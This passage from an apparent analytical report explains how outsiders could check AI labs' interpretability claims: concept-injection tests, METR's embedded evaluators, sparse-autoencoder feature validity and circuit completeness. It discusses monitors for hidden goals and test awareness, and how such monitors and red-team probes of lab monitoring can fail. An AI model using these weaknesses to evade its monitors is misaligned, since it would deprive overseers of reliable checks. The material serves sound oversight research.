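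An outside checker could test those numbers with restricted queries. The checker would send Anthropic a shuffled list of 600 runs: 200 with a concept injected, 200 with a random direction of the same length, and 200 with no injection. Anthropic would return every answer. A success rate of 20% would then have a sampling error of about three percentage points, and zero false positives in the 200 runs without injection would put the true false-positive rate below about 1.5%. If random directions produced as many reports of an injection as real concepts did, Claude would be detecting disturbances rather than thoughts. Asking a few unrelated questions during injection, all with the correct answer "no", would show whether injection just makes Claude say "yes" more often. The checker would still have to trust Anthropic to run the list as written, unless an independent observer was on site.

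### METR's researchers at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that the company had started to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR. The team has six members, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, which carries a Reuters report. They have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. Other METR researchers, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on different projects, cannot see the team's work.

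METR will publish its assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto its findings on risks, incidents or company practices. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. These are better terms than other evaluators get. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit at the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, does a narrow review and needs approval to publish. METR's terms may also be better than Anthropic first wanted. CNA notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

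It is unclear whether the six can read or change Claude's activations. They might, because their access matches that of the risk assessment teams, and Anthropic uses interpretability in its risk assessments. But the terms that CNA reports don't mention activations or weights, and they exclude model architecture, customer data and legally privileged information. Accounts of the architecture rule differ. Clubic reports that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. It adds that Anthropic generally tries to share architecture, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, lists architecture among the details that Anthropic may remove from publications.

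The access an interpretability check needs depends on the claim. To judge whether a circuit is complete, a researcher has to know which components exist and how they connect. Testing a steering vector takes much less access, because the researcher only needs to be able to add the vector, add a random direction for comparison, and read the output. A funder who wants the embedded team to check an interpretability claim should ask METR whether its terms cover the specific experiment.

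The funder should also ask whether METR wants to do the check. METR describes its work as measuring what AI agents can do, whether they might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions. METR's *Updates* lists no publication up to 5 November 2026 whose title mentions checking an interpretability result. The closest is probably its October review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, argues in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

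Another METR project, which measured how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, gives an idea of what inside access can produce. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the project is separate from the embedded team. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks and included around fifteen interviews.

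METR used this access to reach conclusions that partly differed from the company's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers can check only part of that reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its high-level conclusions. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster. That reason seems weaker for many interpretability results. Success and false-positive rates for concept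 injection, for example, would hardly help a competitor train a better model, so a grant agreement could specify in advance that such numbers can be published.

Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff writing in a personal capacity, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies rarely make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Publication rights alone won't fix this problem. An embedded team needs a precisely worded claim as much as an outside team does.

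Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replies that banks get whole teams, rotating staff and processes that have been examined for decades. He expects the six to spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents and to leave important things unreviewed. He would still rather have the arrangement than not, and wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable.

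Krell is right about an audit of the whole company, but his objection is much weaker against a check of one claim. In March 2026 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one staff member attacked part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several novel vulnerabilities. The concept-injection test above would also be a small job for someone with the right tools.

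It is difficult to generalise from the results a small team checks. Suppose the team checks 30 of Anthropic's internal interpretability results, drawn at random, and finds that all of them hold. Up to about 10% of the company's results could still be wrong, since at that error rate a random sample of 30 would contain no wrong results about 4% of the time. Even this estimate requires the team to have a complete list of results and draw the sample itself. If Anthropic suggests the 30, or the team checks the ones it has time for, the remaining results could be much worse.

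## Testing whether features mean what they are said to mean

A sparse autoencoder produces a long list of directions, and a person or a language model then labels each one. Either step can go wrong, because the model being studied may never use the direction, or the label may fit only the few texts that the labeller read.

### What the training objective leaves open

Researchers train an SAE by adjusting its dictionary until the following quantity, averaged over a great many activations, is as small as they can get it:

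loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

Here *ĥ* is the SAE's reconstruction of *h*, so the first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the active features' strengths, which are never negative. A larger *λ* gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Some newer designs, such as TopK, drop the penalty. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each activation and sets the rest to zero.

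The formula does not include what the model does with *h* next. In *Position*, Joshi and colleagues therefore treat a trained SAE as evidence of one sparse description of the activations, which may not be the only one. If two of the model's features always occur together in the training texts, the SAE receives only their sum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate such features without further assumptions.

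The penalty can also make a wrong dictionary score better than the right one. Suppose the model represents the word "elephant" by adding two directions at right angles, one for words that begin with "e" and one for elephants, each with strength 1. An SAE whose dictionary contains those two directions reconstructs the word perfectly, with a penalty of 2*λ*. Another SAE replaces the elephant direction with one that points along the sum of the two. It also reconstructs the word perfectly, but it uses only one feature, of strength √2, so its penalty is about 1.41*λ*. Training therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the "begins with e" feature does not activate on "elephant". Sharkey and colleagues list this problem, known as feature absorption, among the reasons to doubt that sparser means more interpretable. A "deception" feature could likewise fail to activate on some form of deception,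 and that form might be very common.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested whether an SAE's loss is a reliable guide to how many true features it has recovered. They made artificial activations from features they had chosen, so they could count how many each SAE found. They packed 3,200 features into lists of only 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time, and set each SAE to the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the features (one of them, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%.

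The researchers then made some features much rarer than others, as they are in real language. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. This is a problem for safety work because a plan to sabotage an employer should show up in very few texts. Unlike real features, the artificial ones were independent of one another, but the researchers argue that correlations would only make recovery harder.

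Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on large models don't reach a very low loss. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

A checker has to test the features themselves. This means testing whether a feature's label predicts when the feature is active on new text, and whether changing the feature changes the model's behaviour as the label implies. The checker should also test whether features from an untrained network score just as well, whether training the SAE again produces the same features, and whether the features beat a plain probe. A claim doesn't always have to pass every test. An alarm that works is useful even if a second training run would not find the same feature, but that failure would refute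 a claim to have listed everything a model represents.

### Does the label predict activity on new text?

Outsiders were able to test whether the neuron explanations that GPT-4 wrote for OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2 XL were accurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), funded partly by a grant from Open Philanthropy, audited 300 explanations drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8 on OpenAI's own measure. That measure is the correlation between the neuron's real activity and the activity that GPT-4 predicts from the explanation.

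For each neuron they built two sets of sentences. They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each one in a sentence, to test whether the neuron was active whenever the label applied. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the label, to test whether the neuron was active only when the label applied. They checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% valid.

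Treating the label as a prediction, they defined

precision = share of the texts fitting the label that activate the neuron

recall = share of the texts activating the neuron that fit the label

GPT-4's labels averaged 0.64 for precision and 0.50 for recall. Randomly assigned labels scored zero on the measure combining the two, so GPT-4's labels carried some information, but they were wrong too often to rely on. A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and it was active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. OpenAI's score did not help identify the better labels within this group, since its correlation with the outside score was −0.1.

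The company's measure missed these errors because it used only ten excerpts per neuron, five on which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001", so half of what the label predicts is false. The score will not reflect this error unless one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of this is about 0.5%.

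GPT-2 XL is an old model and these were neurons rather than SAE features, but the usual way of scoring SAE labels has a similar weakness. In the version that Korznikov and colleagues used, a language model receives the label and 100 texts, 50 that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't. The model can separate the two groups using almost any label that is roughly on topic.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a feature labeled "deception" responds to the words "lie", "lying" and "liar". A checker first shows a judge only the label and 100 texts, of which 50 are those that activate the feature most strongly and 50 are random. The judge says which texts should activate the feature. The checker then adds 50 near misses, texts about deception that don't activate the feature, such as accounts of a forged invoice, a bluff at poker or a spy's cover story. Finally, the checker replaces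 the 50 strongest texts with 50 drawn from all levels of activity, and 20 of these are about people lying on beaches or in bed.

| Texts in the test | Active texts judged to fit | Inactive texts judged to fit | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 strongest, 50 random | 48 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 98% | 96% |
| The same, plus 50 near misses | 48 of 50 | 47 of 100 | 51% | 96% |
| 50 active at any strength, 50 random, 50 near misses | 29 of 50 | 47 of 100 | 38% | 58% |

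The near misses lower precision but do not change recall, because recall depends only on the active texts. The sunbathers appeared only in a fairer sample of active texts. For a company using the feature as an alarm, precision in this sense is the share of real deception that the alarm catches, and recall is the share of alarms that are genuine. The company in this example would have expected to catch nearly all deception but would miss the forged invoice.

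The 38% also depends on the checker's decision to add 50 near misses, and adding 200 would have made it much lower. Sampling from everything the label covers, as Huang and colleagues did, is fairer than collecting only failures. The result refutes only the label, since the same feature would probably pass under the label "words for lying, in either sense".

Many labels are too vague to test in this way. More than 30% of the explanations in OpenAI's set contain the phrase "related to". One is "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover all Italian food or only pizza toppings.

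### Would an untrained network do as well?

We can't conclude from good labels that an SAE has found something the model learned if an SAE produces equally good labels from a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using open-weight Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models, on copies with their parameters replaced by random numbers, and on the models as they were before training.

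They then sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a language model write labels. They scored each label by having a language model use it to predict whether the marked words in a text had activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped across layers. In the smallest model, the random networks scored relatively low, which fits an earlier finding by Anthropic that label scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

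The researchers ran a control that gave every occurrence of a word, such as "bridge", a fresh set of random numbers. Scores fell almost to chance. This shows that the scoring method does not give everything a high score, and it suggests why random networks score well. An untrained network still turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so an SAE can find a feature for that word. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, a feature whose label began "Nouns denoting people who train others" responded to "trainers" whether the text was about staff at a tennis club, training equipment or Asics shoes.

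Heap and colleagues also found a measure that did distinguish trained models from random ones. They checked whether each feature's activity was concentrated on one word or spread over many. Features became less tied to single words in later layers of trained models, but not of random models. Some features in the trained models responded to many different words and still had labels that explained their activity well, as one would expect of an abstract concept. A checker could therefore leave out single-word features and compare the rest.

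In the essay *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga reads the study as evidence that automated labelling is still poor, rather than that SAEs are poor. That seems mostly right, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models. But even on this reading, high average label scores are not good evidence that a company has found its model's concepts.

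Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model, freezing those parts at random values and training the rest. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google. In the main comparison, the partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on labels, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. When a single feature was used to predict a concept such as sentiment, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72.

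The results depend heavily on how random these SAEs were. In the version that came closest to the trained SAEs on most measures, directions could move during training as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that are the same and 0 for two at right angles.) Up to 36% of a direction's squared length could therefore come from training. That is a lot of room in Gemma-2-2B, where each activation is a list of 2,304 numbers and two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully frozen versions did worse, explaining 58–60% of the variation in the activations, against 85% for a trained SAE of the same design. When the researchers froze the part that determines when each feature is active, only about 30% of features had label scores above 0.7.

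The paper's claim that its baselines "match" trained SAEs is therefore too strong for the stricter baselines, except for some of the single-feature predictions. The authors call their findings a critique of evaluation methods and not a verdict on SAEs. Funders could still use the findings in grant agreements, by requiring anyone who reports a score for an SAE on a model of this size to also report the score of a partly random one. This would take little computing, since each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor.

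### Do the features come back?

Training an SAE starts from random numbers, which a setting called the seed determines. If an SAE finds the model's own units, a different seed should lead to the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. They changed only the seed and kept the model, the data and the order of the data fixed.

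Features come out in a different order each time an SAE is trained, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs every feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall. Each feature has two sets of weights, one that detects it in the activations and one that writes it into the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared only if both sets of weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each set.

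Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on the smaller model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Two with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the other eight.

Some unshared features were meaningful. Shared features had better label scores on average, but one SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, with a label score of 0.865, and its closest match in the other SAE was unrelated. Such differences between SAEs matter most when a company claims that its model lacks a feature. If the company trains one SAE and finds no feature for sabotage, an SAE trained with a different seed might have one.

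Overlap depends on choices a company can make. Larger dictionaries reduced it and longer training increased it. SAEs with the older penalty in the formula above overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs of this older type had found more than 90% of features shared. The choice between the two designs is awkward because TopK recovered the most true features in the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues. Recurrence also does not prove that a feature is real, since two SAEs with the same training objective can make the same mistake, such as leaving "elephant" out of "begins with e".

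Outsiders can misread such comparisons if they don't know how a company trained its SAEs. Another group had reported that features matched well between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, using SAEs that Google DeepMind had released. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's team that it had started all of them from the same random seed, and they think the good match probably depends on that.

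A related problem affects claims that separately trained *models* learn the same features. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of the small model Pythia-70m that were trained with different seeds. 98% of features matched by the usual measure, which compares the directions in two dictionaries. But an SAE trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than guessing the average would. Applying a rotation fitted on one batch of data to the activations restored nearly all of the performance. McCann concludes that the copies do the same things in differently rotated coordinates. The 98% match is puzzling if so, because a random rotation should leave matching directions nearly at right angles. This is also one independent researcher's work on very small models. Checkers can still guard against the problem by running the SAE on the second model as well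 as comparing dictionaries.

### Do the features beat a plain probe?

A company can detect harmful requests without an SAE by fitting a probe to the raw activations, which gives each new request a score of the form *w·h* + *c*. The SAE version fits the same kind of rule to the feature strengths, usually allowing only a few features. Researchers had good reason to expect the SAE version to do better when data are scarce or messy, because a rule built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to fit coincidences in the training examples.

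Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAE probes improve on ordinary methods across a large collection of datasets, including under difficult conditions. Their comparison is a good model for other checks. They let a procedure choose among ordinary methods, then among ordinary methods plus SAE probes, and compared the results. SAE probes occasionally won on individual datasets, but the researchers could not find a way of adding them that gave a consistent gain.

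Sharkey and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Kantamneni's group that a single SAE feature was more accurate than the official labels on a standard language dataset, which suggested that SAEs could find errors in data. The 2025 paper reports that simple methods without SAEs do about as well at spotting poor data and finding misleading correlations. The earlier finding was true, but it lacked a strong baseline. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the group calls its new results "substantially more negative" than those in its earlier post.

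The study weakens the argument that a company should rely on SAE features in its monitors because they are more robust. It doesn't show that the features are meaningless, since a feature could mean exactly what its label says and still perform worse than a probe that combines hundreds of weak signals. The study wasn't fully independent of the companies, because two of its five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind.

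### Google DeepMind's negative results

DeepMind had invested heavily in the method. In an earlier progress update, its interpretability team said its main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. In 2024 Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced a new design meant to avoid problems that the sparsity penalty causes. One such problem is that the SAE reports every feature's strength as a little lower than it is. If a feature's true strength is 1 and the SAE reports *f*, the feature's share of the loss is (1 − *f*)² + *λf*, where *λ* is the weight of the penalty, and this is smallest at *f* = 1 − *λ*/2. The team also released a large set of SAEs for Gemma 2, which outside researchers have used widely.

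In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, published results that cast doubt on this investment. They tested whether SAEs would help detect harmful intent in users' prompts that differed from the training data. This is a fair test of usefulness because a monitor in real use constantly receives new kinds of prompt. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, which the team described as very good and needing little compute. The team said that this result and parallel work had led it to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority for the time being.

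Readers have reason to trust this result more than a favourable one, because the team had built and promoted the method and named it as a main goal. But the result comes from one task, and the team published it informally because it did not think the work suited a paper. The task also favoured probes, because the researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it.

The change of priorities lasted, and in December 2025 Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that his team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team would instead choose tasks that stand in for a real safety goal and measure whether a method helps with them on current models. One of his examples was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises when it is being tested, where simple steering had worked better than complex methods.

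DeepMind published evidence against its own methods, and its staff also contributed to the probing study. This weakens the argument that outside checks are needed because companies will never publish such evidence. However, DeepMind had an easy replacement ready, and a negative result about SAEs did not make any of its products look unsafe. A company whose published safety case rests on a particular steering vector would have more to lose by being equally candid. Outsiders cannot tell how many unfavourable results companies have withheld.

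### Does changing the feature change behaviour?

Even a perfectly accurate label does not show that the model uses the feature, since prediction alone is evidence at the lowest of the three causal levels. Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the feature. For example, a competent model completes the prompt "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". The checker runs the model on "The year after 2000 is", records the value of a neuron labelled "years", and puts that value into the run on the 2023 prompt. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer "2001".

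They ran swaps of this kind for several groups of neurons, with labels such as numbers, verbs and locations. Except on numbers, choosing neurons by GPT-4's labels worked about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing neurons by how closely their activity followed the relevant words worked much better, and in the first layer the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. So the network did contain the information, but the labels identified the wrong neurons. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the behaviour, so a failed test on one neuron is weak evidence that its label is wrong.

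Korznikov and colleagues used a similar test for SAE features. The aim is to make the model say that Paris is in Japan instead of France, while it still says that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at making the change with success at leaving other facts alone. Trained SAEs scored about 0.72–0.74, and SAEs with completely random directions scored 0.57–0.62. The looser baseline reached 0.78 at one setting, higher than the trained SAEs. Successful editing is therefore some evidence for learned features, but only to the extent that trained SAEs outscore random ones, and that margin is fairly small.

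Steering is the intervention companies use most often. In a good result, the labelled concept appears in the output and the model still does what the user asked. A model that replies "bridge bridge bridge" to a request for a recipe fails the second condition. Controls matter as much here as in the other tests, because simply asking a model to write about bridges can also make it do so.

*AxBench* (2025), by Wu and colleagues, is the best-known outside comparison. The benchmark pairs instructions with concepts, and a language model writes both ordinary answers to an instruction and answers that incorporate the concept. The paper's main result, stated in its subtitle, is that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". This hurt SAEs' reputation more than failing on label scores would have, because controlling a model's behaviour had seemed to be one of their main uses.

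A partial answer came in May 2026, when Jørgensen and Hansen argued in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench had underrated SAEs. They built a procedure that uses labelled examples to choose which feature to steer with and to label it. With these features, SAEs came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a method of retraining a model with little compute by adding a small number of parameters. Even when they used only the parts of the procedure that rely on interpretability, the chosen features' effects matched their labels surprisingly well.

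Much of the fault therefore lies with the labels rather than the dictionary. The SAE often contained a direction that would have worked, but the original label had led researchers to a different one. This also narrows the SAE's contribution, because someone with enough labelled examples to find the right feature could have used them to train a probe or a steering vector directly, and performance "close to" LoRA's is not an improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that very sparse features may not be necessary for successful steering, which is another reason not to treat the sparsity term in the loss as a measure of meaning.

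AxBench suggests a further control on the steering vectors Anthropic used to suppress test awareness. They should outperform a vector made by a simpler method, as well as random directions, and leave unrelated behaviour unchanged.

### The case for SAEs as a tool of discovery

The probing and steering comparisons all begin with a concept the researchers already had in mind. The main defence of SAEs is that they are the wrong tool for working with known concepts. Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues make this argument in a 2025 paper titled "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts", which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites. The same researchers had already proposed using SAEs to generate hypotheses.

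The argument is a good one, because training a probe requires labelled examples, which nobody can collect for a habit that nobody suspects, while an SAE can be trained without labels. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 transcripts in which a model behaved oddly and 10,000 in which it didn't. The auditor can list the features that are more active in the first group, read the texts that activate them most, and perhaps notice that the model behaves oddly whenever a user mentions a deadline. Once the auditor knows to look for deadlines, they can collect examples, train an ordinary probe and run an ordinary intervention.

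This is quite a good reply to the results of Kantamneni and colleagues and of DeepMind. If a tool's purpose is to suggest what to probe for, being worse than a probe at finding a known concept is not a serious failing. It is also a good reply to AxBench, because the auditor can use another method to steer once the concept has been identified.

It helps less with the other criticisms. A wrong label can send an auditor after the wrong concept, though if someone then checks the lead, the error only wastes time. The importance of the comparison with random networks depends on what the auditor wants to learn. A feature that merely detects the word "deadline" is enough to help distinguish two piles of text, even if an untrained network would have yielded it too. But that feature is no evidence that the model represents deadlines as a reason to cut corners.

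Someone looking for ideas can train several SAEs with different seeds and use the features that only one of them finds. But no number of SAEs tried in the published experiments was enough to make the list of features complete. The defence therefore supports claims such as "we found this concept, and a separate test confirms it", but not "we looked through the features and found nothing dangerous".

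Claims of discovery also need a baseline, such as a language model that just reads the same transcripts and suggests what sets them apart. Suppose an SAE produces 40 concepts and 25 hold up on new transcripts, but the language model had already suggested 20 of those 25. The SAE's contribution is then five concepts. A funder can ask whether those five were worth the cost, and they clearly were if one of them is a hidden goal.

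In its investigation of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used SAE features both to find leads and as part of its grounds for believing that the investigation would "likely" have caught broad misaligned goals. The first use is defensible because other tools could follow up whatever the features suggested. The second is harder to defend in the same way, since it depends partly on whether the SAE would have learned features for such goals had they existed. Outsiders could estimate how likely that is by planting rare goals in open models, training SAEs with several seeds, and counting how often any feature picks out the goal.

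## Testing whether a circuit explanation is complete

Circuit claims are about how a model combines its features to produce an answer, which researchers wouldn't know even if every feature had an accurate label. Suppose a company finds and disables a set of components through which its model flatters users. This will stop the flattery only if the model has no other way of producing it, so the company needs to know what its circuit leaves out.

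### Faithfulness and completeness

Researchers score a circuit by ablating parts of the model, which means replacing their activations with something uninformative, such as zeros or an average over many prompts. Let *F*(*S*) be the average performance on a task when only the components in the set *S* work normally and researchers ablate the rest. Let *M* be all the model's components, *C* the circuit and ∅ the empty set. Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance, above the fully ablated baseline, that the circuit recovers:

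faithfulness = [*F*(*C*) − *F*(∅)] / [*F*(*M*) − *F*(∅)]

Subtracting the baseline keeps correct guesses from inflating a circuit's score. Suppose a model answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly, its circuit answers 55% correctly, and a fully ablated model would get about 50% by guessing. The circuit recovers only about half of the model's above-chance performance, even though its raw score is 92% of the model's.

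To test completeness, researchers remove the same group of components *K* from the circuit and from the model, and compare the results:

incompleteness for *K* = |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Kevin Wang and colleagues, introduced a completeness test that removes the same group of components, *K*, from the circuit and from the whole model, then compares their performance on the task. The gap must be small for every possible group *K* of the circuit's components. A separate test, faithfulness, checks that the circuit performs about as well as the model when nothing is removed. The whole model would pass both tests perfectly, so a useful circuit must also be small.

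### A circuit that passes one test and fails the other

Researchers can give a model the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and measure its performance by the logit difference, which is its score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". In a hypothetical model, component E detects that "John" appears twice, and component A uses E's signal to copy "Mary" into the answer. Component B is inactive while A works and takes over if A fails, but it also depends on E's signal. A few minor components add 0.4 to the logit difference whatever happens to the others.

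Researchers who study this model find E and A but miss B. The logit difference is 0 with everything ablated, and the other (invented) values are as follows.

| Components removed | Circuit of E and A | Whole model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| A | 0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| E | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| E and A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The circuit's faithfulness is 3.6 / 4.0, or 90%. But when the researchers remove A, the circuit stops working while the model keeps 85% of its performance. Engineers who disabled A to remove the behaviour would leave it nearly intact. If the researchers add B to the circuit, faithfulness stays at 90%, but the circuit's score never differs from the model's by more than 0.4.

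The last row matters because researchers often run only that test. Arora and colleagues define completeness as the share of performance that survives when they remove the entire circuit from the model, so the ideal score is 0. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) also removes the whole circuit at once, citing earlier arguments that trying too few groups gives unreliable results. In the example above, this quicker test gives 0.4 / 4.0, or 10%, which looks good. But removing E also disables B, so the test doesn't reveal the backup. A good score on whole-circuit removal is therefore weak evidence against backups that share early components with the main route.

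### Backup components in GPT-2

Wang's group found real backups when it traced this naming task in GPT-2 small, an early open-weight model. The circuit it found consists of attention heads, which are components that move information from one word's position to another. Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and "Name Mover Heads" copy the remaining name into the answer. When the researchers disabled all the Name Mover Heads, performance fell by only 5% because other heads took over. The researchers added the eight most influential of these to the circuit, although only four had closely resembled Name Mover Heads before the researchers disabled the originals.

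The enlarged circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. The researchers then looked for groups of components whose removal would expose a gap between the circuit and the model. They couldn't try every group, since a circuit of just 30 components has more than a billion. They tried random groups and whole classes of heads, and every gap was small. They then built groups one component at a time, always adding the component that widened the gap most, and found gaps as large as 3.09, nearly the model's full logit difference.

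The best-studied circuit in a language model fails its discoverers' own completeness test, and it would have passed if they had stopped after the two easier searches. They reported this themselves, but a company may be less candid. A funder who pays for a circuit check should therefore pay mostly for the search, and have someone other than the circuit's discoverers do it. The search showed that something was missing, but the groups with the largest gaps mixed heads that do different jobs, and the researchers could not say what the missing parts did.

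### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Faithfulness also depends on easily overlooked details of the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the GPT-2 naming circuit in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varying how they ablated everything outside it. Miller worked at FAR AI, a research nonprofit, and the other two were independent.

The tests varied in three ways. They ablated either a component's whole output or only its connections to particular later components. They replaced the ablated activations with either an average over prompts that name three different people or the activations from one such prompt. They left the circuit's attention heads intact either at every word or only at the words where the explanation gives them a role.

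The original method gave a score of 87%. Scores for the other combinations ranged from below 0%, where the circuit favored the wrong name, to above 100%, where it favored the right name more strongly than the full model does. The version that best matches the original hypothesis (connections, at specific words) had a median score well above 100%. Miller and colleagues found that scores for two other published circuits were similarly sensitive to the choice of method.

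A circuit's score can also depend on whether the results are averaged across prompts before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 for the circuit and 2.25 for the model, so the circuit scores 89%. Computing each percentage first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the GPT-2 circuit when they computed percentages first.

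Scores also varied widely between prompts, which the average doesn't show. Under a method close to the original, the middle half of prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores can get this large when the full model barely prefers either name, because the denominator is then close to zero. An average near 100% may therefore combine prompts on which the circuit scores far above 100% with prompts on which it scores far below. For a safety claim, the worst prompts matter more than the average because an attacker can choose the prompt.

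Different ablation methods can give different answers about which connections a circuit needs, without any of the methods being mistaken. Miller and colleagues tested this on tiny models that were not trained. A compiler had translated a known program into the models' parameters, so the true algorithm was available for comparison. One connection in one of these models carries only the positions of the words. It seems unnecessary when its activations are replaced with those from another input, because positions are the same for every input and nothing changes. Setting the activations to zero destroys the position information, which makes the connection seem essential. An earlier study had counted such connections as part of the correct circuit, but it tested search algorithms that swap activations between inputs, so the algorithms seemed to miss parts of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues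 counted only the connections that matter under swapping, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

The correct circuit for a set of prompts depends on the ablation method, and the right method depends on the question. Ablating with averages over similar prompts tests how the model picks the right name, given that it is going to write a name. Ablating with zeros also tests how it comes to write a name at all. A company and a checker who use different ablations can get different scores without either having made a mistake, so they should agree on the method before the test. A proposal that promises to "measure the circuit's faithfulness" without naming the ablation method is not yet specific enough to fund.

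### Different circuits for the same behaviour

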